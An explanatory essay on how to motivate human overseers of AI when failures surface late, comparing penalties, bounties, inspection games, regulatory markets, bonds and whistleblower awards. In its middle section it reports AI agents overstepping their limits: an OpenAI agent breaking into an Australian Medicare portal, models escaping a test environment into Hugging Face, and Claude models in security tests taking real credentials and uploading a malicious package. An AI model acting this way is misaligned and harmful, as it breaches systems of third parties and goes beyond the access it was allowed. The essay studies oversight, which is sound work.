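# How to motivate the human overseers of AI systems when failures surface late

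## AI overseers and the problem of late failures

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what AI systems do, or check the companies that build them. For example, a doctor reviews a diagnosis that a program has suggested, a testing firm tries to make a model misbehave before its release, or a government inspector asks a company for its safety records. Lawmakers rely heavily on these people, and much of the writing about them is about whether they can do the job at all. Why they would do it well is a separate question. A careful check and a careless one often result in the same signed form, and the difference may show only months or years later, if it ever does.

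Every arrangement for overseeing AI has three parties. The developer builds the AI system. The overseer, a person or an organisation, has the job of checking the system or its developer. The principal is whoever the overseer should serve, such as a government, the public, a company's board or a client. Economists use the word "principal" for anyone who gives someone else a task and cannot see how much effort that person puts in. They often recommend paying that person by results, but this is difficult when the results take years to arrive.

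In practice the parties overlap. A developer may pick and pay the outside firm that tests its models, which makes it both the client and the company under inspection. The public would bear much of the harm from a bad test but has no contract with either company. Developers also have their own staff check their systems, and some now let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### Who the overseers are

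*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) divides overseers by whether they take part in the decision itself. "First-degree" overseers take part in it, and the output could have been different without them. Examples are judges who read an algorithm's risk score before ruling on a defendant and content moderators who decide whether a flagged post stays online. "Second-degree" overseers, such as auditors and people who review a system's logs, can only correct what has already happened. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has both kinds. Its moderators rule on posts, and its Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the board decided to restore a post that the company's partly automated system had removed.

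Testers who examine a model before its release do not fit this scheme well, since they neither take part in the model's decisions nor correct them afterwards. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) instead reserve "control" for operational measures, before or during a system's use, that prevent failures. They use "oversight" to cover review after the fact and policy and governance work. They count red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weak points, as oversight because it identifies problems that some form of control must then fix.

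How soon overseers learn of their mistakes matters more for their motivation than either boundary. A moderator who wrongly deletes a post may face an appeal the same week, while a tester who wrongly clears a model may hear nothing for years.

### Competence and incentives

Laux argues that oversight fails because overseers lack competence or have the wrong incentives. People rely too much on a machine's advice (automation bias), or reject it even when it is more accurate than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Laux cites a 2022 survey by Ben Green, which concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight that policies assign to them, but Laux adds that researchers still dispute the evidence on these biases. Incentives are a problem because an overseer may have too little time to form an independent view, or may grow tired and bored. An auditor may also go easy on a client in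 the hope of further commissions, which leads towards capture, where an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees.

It is hard to tell from outside whether an overseer lacks skill or effort. A reviewer who approves ninety-nine good outputs and then a bad one may have been unable to spot the error, or may have stopped reading somewhere around the fiftieth output. The temptation to stop reading grows as AI errors become rarer.

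European law has so far dealt mainly with overseers' competence. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

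None of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for stand-alone uses like those above, and the later one is for AI inside products that EU safety rules already cover.

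Laux's 2023 complaint concerned the draft Act and its proposed amendments, but it also fits the final wording of Article 14. The article lists what overseers must be able to do but gives little guidance on what would make their work effective. It also doesn't specify what an overseer gains by being careful or loses by being careless.

Laux's own answer borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can rely on officials because those officials face elections, courts and rival bodies. Laux applies this idea to AI oversight in six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. Several of these directly affect overseers' motives. Periodical mandates would rotate auditors, so that none could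 count on repeat business from the same developer. Collective decisions, like those of a jury, guard against a single corruptible member. Limits on each institution's powers allow one overseer to check another, and rights of appeal let people contest decisions that have hurt them.

These arguments come from political theory, and no trial has tested the whole package. Laux writes that the effect of incentives and motivation on overseers needs further research. He also concedes that the principles can conflict, since rotation protects an auditor's impartiality but may deprive the auditor of the experience needed for good vetting. When failures surface late, rotation could also weaken the motive it should protect, because an auditor on a short mandate may have moved on to other clients before anyone finds the fault.

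### Three kinds of delay

A failure can be linked to an overseer's mistake late for three reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose an evaluator clears a model in March after skipping a test. The failure happens late if the weakness does no harm until customers connect the model to their payment systems two years later. People notice the failure late if the model starts leaking customer data in April but nobody reads the logs until the following spring. Investigators trace it late if everyone sees the leak in April but they need a year to establish which test should have caught it and who skipped that test.

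Two incidents from 2026 show how such delays arise even when the failure is immediate. One occurred in June, during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI asked an agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent tried and failed to access non-public data held by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to between four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. An earlier Information Age report, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, gives the date as 18 June, probably because of the time difference.

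OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past runs. The company waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia, a gap it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September it sent the notice to an email address where members of the public can send security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found it a day and a half later in a routine check of the inbox, and by Information Age's account the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email had arrived. About three months passed between the break-in and the prime minister's office learning of it, and the government's own handling accounts for some of that delay.

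The harm was small. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI reported that its own review had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI had developed the agent, and its staff were also the only overseers who could see what the agent had done. The Australian public therefore depended on the company both to notice the breach and to disclose it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech trade-press report, points out that disclosure of such incidents was at the time entirely at the companies' discretion. The Australian government has since accepted proposals for immediate mandatory reporting and for a regulator that can impose sanctions, and plans to legislate for them in 2027.

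In the other incident, the safety test itself caused the damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside security firm, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the models did have access. In six runs, they reached real systems belonging to three organisations. One model took login credentials from a real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.

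The earliest of these breaches dated back to April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The evidence had been in stored records for up to three months, and Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly. Still, a one-day review in April might not have been enough, because the reviewers in July knew what to look for. Two days before the review began, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

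The Hugging Face attack led to both discoveries. It prompted two companies to go back through their records, and OpenAI's review of past runs turned up the Medicare breach. Routine checks had caught neither failure, and without such a public accident both might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Anthropic found the technical cause quickly, but responsibility was harder to trace because the mistake lay in what two firms had each assumed about the other. The company writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with what engineers call a blameless postmortem, an inquiry that looks for causes without assigning fault to individuals. That may well be the best way to get the repairs done, but it produces no finding of fault on which to base a later penalty.

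### How large a later penalty must be

To see how these delays affect an overseer's motives, suppose an overseer must decide whether to check a case carefully or skim it. Checking carefully takes an extra amount c of time and effort. The case contains an error with probability p, and if it does, careful checking raises the chance of catching it by q. The probability that skimming lets through an error that careful checking would have caught is therefore p × q, which is usually small.

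Now suppose that the only thing pushing the overseer towards care is a penalty S for a missed failure. Two further quantities weaken it. The first, a, is the chance that somebody later finds the missed failure and traces it to this overseer. The other is d, the factor by which waiting shrinks the penalty in the overseer's eyes, because a loss in five years weighs less than the same loss tomorrow. Skimming then adds p × q × a × d × S to the overseer's expected losses and saves c. Careful work is worth the overseer's while only if the added loss is at least as large as the saving, which gives the basic condition:

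S ≥ c ÷ (p × q × a × d)

A reward that the overseer collects years later, and only if no missed failure has come to light by then, works the same way. An overseer who skims loses the reward with probability p × q × a, and d reduces its present value just as it reduces that of a fine.

Some hypothetical but plausible numbers illustrate the size of S. Suppose careful work costs $2,000, perhaps a day or two of a specialist's time, one case in fifty contains an error (p = 2%), and care raises the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points (q = 0.5). If people discovered every miss immediately and traced it to the overseer, a and d would both equal 1, and a penalty of $200,000 would be enough. Now suppose that people trace only half of all misses (a = 0.5), that doing so takes five years, and that each year of delay reduces the weight the overseer gives the penalty by 10%. Then d = 0.59, and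 the penalty needed to motivate $2,000 worth of work rises to about $680,000.

The table varies the last two assumptions and keeps the rest. The figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real overseer.

| Share of misses traced (a) | Wait | Smallest S that motivates care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | None | $200,000 |
| Half | None | $400,000 |
| Half | 5 years | $680,000 |
| Half | 10 years | $1.15 million |
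| One in ten | 5 years | $3.4 million |

Poor tracing does more damage here than delay. Going from a five-year wait to a ten-year wait raises the necessary penalty by about 70%, while going from half of misses traced to one in ten multiplies it by five. The 2026 incidents are consistent with this. A three-month delay at the same yearly factor leaves d at about 0.97, which hardly matters. A principal should worry more that a could easily have been close to zero in the Medicare and Anthropic cases. Long delays probably also lower a, because firms delete records and staff move on.

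The condition assumes an overseer who cares only about S and the effort saved, knows all the probabilities, and treats a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $200,000 as equal to losing $2,000 for certain. Real overseers have professional pride, colleagues who may notice sloppy work, and a dislike of large gambles, and any of these would lower the S that a principal needs. Some also have reasons to look away, such as a client who would rather not hear bad news, and those raise it. The condition is best read as a measure of how large a late penalty or reward would have to be if it were the overseer's only incentive to work carefully.

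There are four proposed remedies. First, the principal can pay the overseer a bounty only if they find a failure or a violation. Second, it can penalise the overseer once a missed failure comes to light, by fining them, withholding future pay, or clawing back past pay. Third, a source that the developer does not control can pay the overseer a fixed fee, whatever they report. Fourth, the principal can give the overseer a stake in the long-run outcome, for instance by holding back part of their pay for years and releasing it only if no failure has surfaced.

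## Rewarding overseers for the failures they find

One advantage of bounties is that the principal can reward overseers soon after they find a failure. An evaluator who gets a model to reveal a customer's card number has proof the same day, and the principal can check it and pay that week, without waiting for customers to lose money or for investigators to work out who missed the failure.

A prompt bounty therefore avoids both of the factors that made late penalties so expensive. If each find earns a bounty R, the condition for careful work becomes

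R ≥ c ÷ (p × q)

The bounty needed does not depend on the chance of tracing a miss (a) or the discount for waiting (d). With the earlier figures, where careful work raises the chance of a find by one percentage point, a bounty of $200,000 is enough. The penalty would have to be about $680,000 if people trace half of all misses after five years, and it would work only on overseers who have that much to lose. The principal can probably afford the bounty. If skimming would have caught nothing, the bounty costs an average of $2,000 per case, the same as the extra work.

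Rare failures make bounties harder to run. In the test records that Anthropic searched, only about one run in 23,500 had reached real systems. A reviewer who spent a dollar's worth of effort on each run and caught every bad one would need a bounty of about $23,500 per bad run to break even. Income would also be very uneven. In the $200,000 example, an overseer who checks 100 cases a year finds an average of one extra error a year, but finds none in more than a third of years. Most people would want some base pay as well, or a larger bounty to make up for the risk.

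The principal must also be able to confirm the fault quickly. This is easy when the evaluator provides steps that make the model misbehave every time, but much harder when the evaluator suspects that a model would behave badly in a situation nobody has yet created. Bounties probably draw overseers towards faults that are easy to demonstrate, whether or not those are the most dangerous.

All of this treats p, the chance that there is something to find, as fixed. That may be reasonable for an accidental flaw in a model, but it is wrong when a company is deciding whether to skip a safety step, because the company will consider how likely the overseer is to catch it.

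### The inspection game

Economists study this situation with a model called the inspection game. A company decides whether to comply with a rule or violate it, and an overseer decides whether to inspect. Neither knows the other's choice when making its own. An inspection costs the overseer c and always reveals any violation, and finding one earns the overseer the bounty R. The company gains from a violation but pays a fine larger than that gain if the overseer catches it.

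No fixed pair of choices can last. If the company always complied, the overseer would stop paying for inspections. The company would then start violating the rules, the overseer would resume inspecting, and the company would go back to complying. In theory, the only stable arrangement is for both to be unpredictable, with the company violating and the overseer inspecting just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its two options.

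An inspection costs the overseer c and earns a reward of R if it finds a violation, so the overseer breaks even when the share of companies in violation is c ÷ R. A company breaks even on a violation when its gain equals the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection, so that chance settles at the gain ÷ the fine.

Suppose c = 1, R = 10, the company's gain is 5 and the fine is 20. The table shows what happens when the government doubles the fine or the bounty.

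| | Violations | Inspections | Violations that escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Fine doubled to 40 | 10% | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| Bounty doubled to 20 | 5% | 25% | 3.75% |

Doubling the fine halves inspections and leaves the number of violations unchanged. The heavier fine deters companies at first, but overseers then find fewer violations and cut back their inspections until violating is tempting again. Slightly more violations go undetected than before. Doubling the overseers' bounty halves violations, because inspections then pay for themselves even when only one company in twenty is breaking the rule.

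If the game is realistic, a government that wants fewer violations should focus on the overseer's reward and leave the fine unchanged. But a bounty never reduces violations to zero, because an overseer with nothing to find has no reason to look.

An overseer who inspects an innocent company can also lose more than the effort of inspecting. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, include this extra loss in a version of the game designed for AI systems. In the example above, suppose the overseer loses another 2, through complaints and damaged goodwill, whenever an inspection finds nothing. By their formula, violations then settle at (1 + 2) ÷ (10 + 2), or 25%, instead of 10%.

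The players in their version are two language models. A "solver" attempts a task and may give a persuasive wrong answer, while an "auditor" decides whether to send the answer for a closer check. Agarwal and colleagues show that players who adjust their behaviour gradually are not drawn to the balance point, so two models in training may not reach it. They therefore used a separate program to keep adjusting both models' rewards throughout training. In a test with a small coding model, this cut hallucinations (confident but wrong code) by 52% relative to their best baselines. On another coding benchmark, the reduction was 32% compared with a fixed reward. These rewards are numerical signals that change a model's weights, so the experiment with AI auditors is not evidence about how people respond to bounties.

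### When companies see the overseer's effort first

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) reach the opposite conclusion about bounties by changing the order of moves. They study "regulatory markets", which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one of these regulators to show that it meets the targets. Competition is meant to push regulators to invent better tests than a government agency would.

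In the model, the regulator first decides whether to be high-quality, which means investing in good staff and tools, or low-quality. Companies see this choice before deciding whether to develop their AI safely. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the regulator is high-quality.

In Bova and colleagues' model, the government can't observe a regulator's quality directly, so a flat payment to every regulator would change nothing. They compare two payments that depend on results. One is a bounty for each unsafe company the regulator catches. The other, which they call a "vigilant incentive", is a payment the regulator gets by default and loses if it lets an unsafe company through.

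In the main example, being high-quality costs the regulator an extra 1, and the payment is 1.2. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a low-quality one never does. These figures give the following net earnings for the regulator.

| Companies are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Forfeitable pay, high quality | Forfeitable pay, low quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
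| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When companies are always unsafe, a high-quality regulator paid through bounties earns an average of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 and spends 1 on quality, so it loses 0.28. Under forfeitable pay, it keeps the 1.2 only if it catches both of two competing companies, which happens 36% of the time, so it loses an average of 0.57.

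The result depends on the bottom row. Bova and colleagues focus mainly on what they call the dilemma zone, where society would prefer companies to be safe but each company gains by cutting corners to get ahead. In much of this zone, companies behave safely if the regulator is high-quality but not if it is low-quality. Under bounties, a regulator that anticipates this chooses low quality, because high quality costs 1 and leaves no unsafe companies to catch. It earns nothing, and the companies stay unsafe. Under forfeitable pay, a high-quality regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 because no unsafe company got past it, which leaves it 0.2 ahead after costs. A low-quality regulator loses the payment.

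Forfeitable pay therefore works in the model whenever it exceeds the extra cost of quality. The payment must be larger if low-quality regulators sometimes catch unsafe companies by luck, because they then sometimes keep it. If they caught half of the unsafe companies, for example, the payment would have to be above 1.33.

Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that mostly copied whichever of their peers earned more and occasionally tried something new. With bounties, regulators in the dilemma zone learned not to invest, and companies behaved as if no regulatory market existed. With forfeitable pay, many but not all regulators became high-quality. Part of the reason is that once companies have become safe out of habit, a regulator earns 1.2 by slacking off and only 0.2 by staying good (top row of the table). Standards then slip, and unsafe behaviour can return.

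A larger payment would keep more regulators at high quality. By the same calculation, a payment above about 2.8 would make high quality worthwhile for regulators even when every company is unsafe. The drawback, according to Bova and colleagues, is overregulation, because regulators would also catch and slow down companies in low-risk areas where society would rather have the technology sooner.

A bounty of 1.2 with a 60% chance of a catch doesn't cover the cost of 1 even if every company is unsafe, so it would fail in the inspection game as well. Paying 1.2 to every successful regulator also costs the government far more than paying 1.2 per catch. A bigger bounty wouldn't fix the underlying problem, which is that a bounty of any size is worth nothing when there is nobody to catch. At a bounty of 12 and the same detection rate, violations in the inspection game would be about 14%, but the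 bottom row of the table would still show −1. In the simulation, a bounty above about 1.7 would probably produce a cycle in which regulators improve, companies become safer, the bounties stop and the regulators let standards fall again.

### Which model fits AI oversight

The two models disagree because a company in the inspection game has to guess how hard the overseer will look, while a company in the regulatory market can see this before it chooses how to behave. The company in the regulatory market therefore behaves well exactly when a violation would have earned someone a bounty. Visible effort is the better deterrent, because in the dilemma zone it can make every company comply, whereas the inspection game always leaves some violations. But a bounty can't fund that effort, because it pays out only when someone finds a violation.

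AI oversight has features of both. A company that hosts an evaluation can see how many people the evaluator sends, how long they stay and how heavily they use the model. It may not know which behaviours they are looking for or which internal records an inspector will ask to see. Bounties should work better when the overseer can hide more of its work from the company, for instance by arriving unannounced or changing the tests each time.

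In both models, the company also chooses whether an outcome is unsafe. But some failures are unintended, as was presumably the case when OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal. A company can't respond to a diligent evaluator by removing flaws it doesn't know about, so the evaluator can still find them and earn bounties. In AI, bounties are probably best suited to flaws of this kind. A principal can also keep some rewards available by planting known errors among the cases.

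The model of forfeitable pay assumes that the government discovers every miss in time to take the money back, which is hard when failures surface late. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently of the private regulators.

They add two practical objections to bounties. Regulators might fake or exaggerate violations, especially when companies are behaving well and there are few real ones to report. Bounties can also arise unintentionally. If regulators win future contracts by being known for catching companies out, their reputation works as a bounty, with the same faults. Neither point is part of the formal model, which simulates simple imitators and uses no data from real regulators.

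### Tax inspectors who kept a share

Tax collection provides much better evidence. *Tax Farming Redux*, by Khan, Khwaja and Olken, reports an experiment with the provincial government of Punjab, Pakistan, across its entire urban property tax department. The department has 482 local units, each staffed by an inspector, a clerk and a constable. The researchers randomly assigned 218 units to one of three bonus schemes and compared them with the rest over two fiscal years.

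In the simplest scheme, the team shared between 20% and 40% of everything it collected above a benchmark based on the unit's past revenue. Many of the staff on bonuses at least doubled their salaries. A second scheme used the same formula but added or subtracted three-quarters of a base salary depending on the accuracy of the team's assessments and taxpayers' satisfaction, both measured by an independent survey. In the third, a committee of senior tax officials ranked the teams on a broader set of criteria.

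After two years, units on any of the schemes had collected about 10% more than the control group. The simplest scheme, which rewarded only revenue, raised revenue from the current year's taxes the most, by about 16%. The scheme that also measured accuracy and satisfaction raised it by about 8%, and the committee scheme by about 4%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Adding goals beyond revenue therefore gave up a lot of revenue for slightly higher satisfaction and no measurable gain in accuracy. A principal who wants a human evaluator of AI systems to find faults and also to be fair and thorough may face a similar trade-off.

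Almost all the extra money came from a small number of properties. Teams on bonuses entered new or updated valuations for 83 more properties per unit than control teams, and 74 of these were supposedly new to the tax rolls. But more than half of the newly listed properties dated from before 2011, and a third were more than five years old when the experiment began. Khan and colleagues think inspectors had probably known about these buildings all along, so the bonuses seem to have led them to report properties they already knew about more than to find new ones.

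The researchers also found little sign that inspectors made up liabilities to earn more. Their surveyors measured properties independently, and the reassessed ones were on average neither overtaxed nor undertaxed. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of faked findings, although a building is easier to measure than an AI model's safety.

However, the bonuses also appear to have increased bribery. Taxpayers in the bonus areas put the typical bribe for a property like theirs 594 rupees (about $6) higher than taxpayers elsewhere did, a difference of roughly 32%. This estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level. It is also based on what people said others would pay, because few would talk about their own bribes. But taxpayers in the bonus areas also reported more frequent bribes, with stronger statistical support, and the pattern matches what theory predicts.

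Suppose a property owner owes 100 in tax and an inspector could report that nothing is due. For each of them, cheating is as bad as losing 20, because of the risk of punishment or a bad conscience. The owner would save 100 in tax, so he will pay a bribe of up to 80. Without a bonus, the inspector will accept anything above 20, and if they split the difference the bribe is 50. Now give the inspector 30% of all tax collected. Reporting that nothing is due costs him a bonus of 30, so his minimum rises to 50 and the bribe to 65. The government still receives nothing. The owner pays the tax instead of a bribe only if the bonus exceeds 60%, because the inspector's minimum is then more than the 80 the owner will pay.

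A large enough bounty thus ends collusion, while a smaller one raises the bribe needed to keep an overseer silent. In Punjab, the bounty ended collusion over a few valuable properties and apparently raised the bribes for many of the others. An AI developer about to make a major release might value an evaluator's silence at far more than any bounty a principal is likely to offer, and it could pay with something that looks innocent, such as another contract.

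### Why American officers lost their share of the fines

The Punjab scheme revived an old practice. Khan and colleagues mention the tax farmers of ancient Rome and royal France, who bought the right to collect taxes and kept part of the proceeds, and the "tax ferrets" of the nineteenth-century United States, who had strong financial incentives to find undeclared property. Most of the world has since moved to salaried tax officials.

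*Against the Profit Motive* (2013), by the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo, describes how the United States moved away from paying officials for the violations they found. For much of the nineteenth century, customs officers received a share of the fines and forfeitures they brought in, and many public prosecutors earned a fee for each conviction. Congress abolished the customs officers' shares in 1874, and salaries replaced most such payments over the following decades. Parrillo argues that bounties made officers more aggressive, and that lawmakers turned against bounties for this reason. In his account, modern taxes and regulations depend on millions of people complying willingly, and people cooperate less with an official who profits from catching their violations. This is an interpretation of legislative history, so it can't show how much the bounties reduced compliance.

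Bova and colleagues have a similar worry about AI. They fear that setting regulators against AI companies would make it harder to agree on what the risks are, because many of the people who care most about safety work inside those companies. Outside evaluators also often need a company's permission to test a model in depth, and a company has little reason to give it to someone who earns money only by finding fault.

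### Paying people who report violations

Governments still pay bounties to private informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs the best-known programme. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people who volunteer original information can claim an award if it leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The awards must total 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects.

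*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC granted 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The awards averaged about $2.4 million each, and the yearly total varies widely. The table combines award totals from Smoak and from Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* with enforcement figures from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

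| Fiscal year | Awards to whistleblowers | Penalties and repayments in SEC cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $600 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | $255 million | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | $60 million | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | $158 million | $1.1 billion |

The two columns don't move together, partly because awards come long after the tips and cases that earned them. If enforcement stays at its 2026 level, there will be less money to share in later years.

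These awards lack much of the speed that makes bounties attractive. A whistleblower may have proof on the first day but gets paid only after the agency investigates, brings a successful case and collects the fine. In fiscal 2025, the SEC approved an award for a whistleblower whose help had saved its staff a lot of time, but paid nothing at that point because it had not yet collected any money. A whistleblower also depends on the agency's goodwill. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC turned down all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. A principal could avoid these waits by paying an AI bounty as soon as it confirms the fault, but it would have to fund the bounty from something other than the eventual fine.

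Paying people a share of the fine can reward delay, since a violation that goes on longer may bring a bigger penalty. The SEC counters this by reducing awards to people who waited too long without good reason, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025.

Bounties also attract many tips of little value. The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. In fiscal 2026 it received about 26,000, or 400 for every award, although most of those awards were probably for tips from earlier years. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that lawyers for whistleblowers say AI is now producing a surge of tips. Anyone who offered bounties for finding AI failures would have to budget for reading all the tips.

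Most whistleblowers are insiders who came across a violation, whereas an overseer's job is to look for one. The SEC generally doesn't pay whistleblower awards for information that auditors and compliance staff acquire through their work, with some exceptions, such as when 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally. Without this rule, an auditor might keep quiet at work and report the finding to the SEC for an award.

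The main AI whistleblower measures of 2025 protect people who speak up but don't pay them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it reaches overseers inside the companies. It forbids retaliation and allows courts to award legal fees to employees who sue successfully, but gives them no share of any penalty. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, offered reinstatement, back pay and damages to workers who suffer retaliation, but no reward for reporting.

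A bill from April 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, proposed awards for people who report the smuggling of advanced AI chips in breach of US export controls. Bounties suit smuggling unusually well because it is deliberate, several insiders usually know about it, and the resulting fine can pay for the award, none of which is true of a hidden flaw in a model.

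## Penalising overseers for the failures they miss

Bounties reward overseers for faults they can demonstrate, which gives them little reason to look for problems that nobody has defined in advance. Penalties for real failures don't have this gap, because an overseer who loses money whenever a system they cleared does serious harm has to worry about every way that harm could happen, including ways that aren't on any list of tests.

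In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, the prospect of paying for any damage would have given both Anthropic and its supplier, Irregular, a reason to check whether the test environment was really cut off from the internet. A bounty for finding dangerous behaviour by the models would have given nobody that reason. The principal also doesn't need to know what a good check looks like to set a penalty, which helps in a field where tests quickly go out of date.

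In theory, penalties are cheap as well. If people trace only one missed failure in a hundred, the principal can multiply the penalty by a hundred and deter overseers as much as if every failure were traced. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a tiny chance of detection combined with an enormous punishment deters crime at the lowest cost. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* asks why employers spend so much on monitoring their staff instead of using this approach. Two plausible reasons are that courts limit penalty clauses and that harsh punishments damage morale. Both apply to overseers of AI, as do some further problems.

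### What an overseer can lose

Under ordinary liability, a court can order an overseer to compensate the people harmed. A regulator can also withdraw the overseer's licence, ending all the income it would have brought. That threat deters a young firm with decades of business ahead much more than one that is about to close.

The overseer can also put up money in advance. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, suggest that law enforcers post a bond when they take the job and get it back when they leave, unless their employer has dismissed them for misconduct. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, model ordinary workers and calculate the necessary sum by dividing the gain from slacking by the chance of getting caught. This is much the same calculation as the earlier one for the late penalty.

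Akerlof and Katz add that employers rarely ask for such bonds. More often, workers earn little at first and more later if they keep the job, so they gradually build up something to lose. This can't fully replace a bond, because a new recruit has nothing to lose yet and, in the model, slacks until the sum at stake is large enough. An employer can prevent this by paying more than the market rate, or by giving new staff the work that is easiest to check. The same measures would suit a principal who hires a new AI evaluation firm.

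Bonds are rare partly because whoever holds the money may be tempted to keep it. *Why Explicit Performance Bonds Are Absent from Employment Contracts* (Arvan and Esfahani, 1993) argues that the gain from cheating grows with every worker who pays in, while the gain from staying honest has a ceiling. An AI developer would be especially unsuited to holding its own evaluator's bond, since it could threaten to find fault whenever it disliked a report. A neutral trustee would have to hold the money, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when the evaluator loses it.

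The principal's remaining options are to make the overseer's pay forfeitable, as in the model by Bova and colleagues, or to claw it back after paying it. Pensions can serve the same purpose, and *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies this reasoning to American police officers. Critics object that a pension is payment for work already done, so an officer could lose the earnings of a long and mostly blameless career over one bad act.

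### What delay does to forfeitable pay

If low effort saves the overseer 1 and every miss comes to light in time, as Bova and colleagues assume, pay at risk of just above 1 is enough. When failures surface late, imperfect tracing (a) and the wait (d) weaken this threat just as they weaken a fine, and the pay at risk must exceed

1 ÷ (a × d)

If people trace half of all misses (a = 0.5) and take five years to do it (d = 0.59), the figure rises to about 3.4. If they trace only one miss in ten, it is about 17.

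The pay at risk has to be 3.4 times as large, but the principal's total spending doesn't necessarily have to grow in proportion. An overseer who already earns 5 for the job could agree to put 3.4 of it at risk. If the normal fee is only 2, the principal must either raise it or accept careless work.

The figure of 3.4 also holds only if low effort always leads to a miss. That fits companies that cut corners exactly when their overseer is lax, but not accidental flaws, which are much rarer. In the earlier example of a rare error, the sum at risk had to be about $680,000, or 340 times the $2,000 that skimming saved, and no client will pay that much for a single check.

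A bond avoids part of this problem because the same money can cover many cases. An overseer with $680,000 on deposit has a reason to check each of a hundred cases carefully, since one missed failure can cost it the whole sum. But if the overseer suspects that an old miss is about to surface, it expects to lose the bond anyway and has little reason to be careful with new cases.

A bond is also easier to collect than a clawback, because five years after a bad check the evaluation firm may have dissolved or its staff may have spent the money. The initial deposit can be smaller if interest stays in the bond and the overseer forfeits it with the rest. At 4% a year, a bond grows by 22% in five years, so the sum needed at the start falls from 3.4 to about 2.8. But a careful overseer who discounts the future by 10% a year still loses over a quarter of the bond's value to them over those five years,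 and will ask for higher fees in return.

### Overseers who cannot pay for the harm

An AI failure can easily do more damage than an overseer could pay for. Lawyers call an overseer in that position "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. A judgment for $100,000 is no worse for him than one for $30,000, so he takes too little care. He also takes on risky activities that he would avoid if he had to bear their full cost. For an evaluator, that could mean accepting assignments it isn't equipped to carry out.

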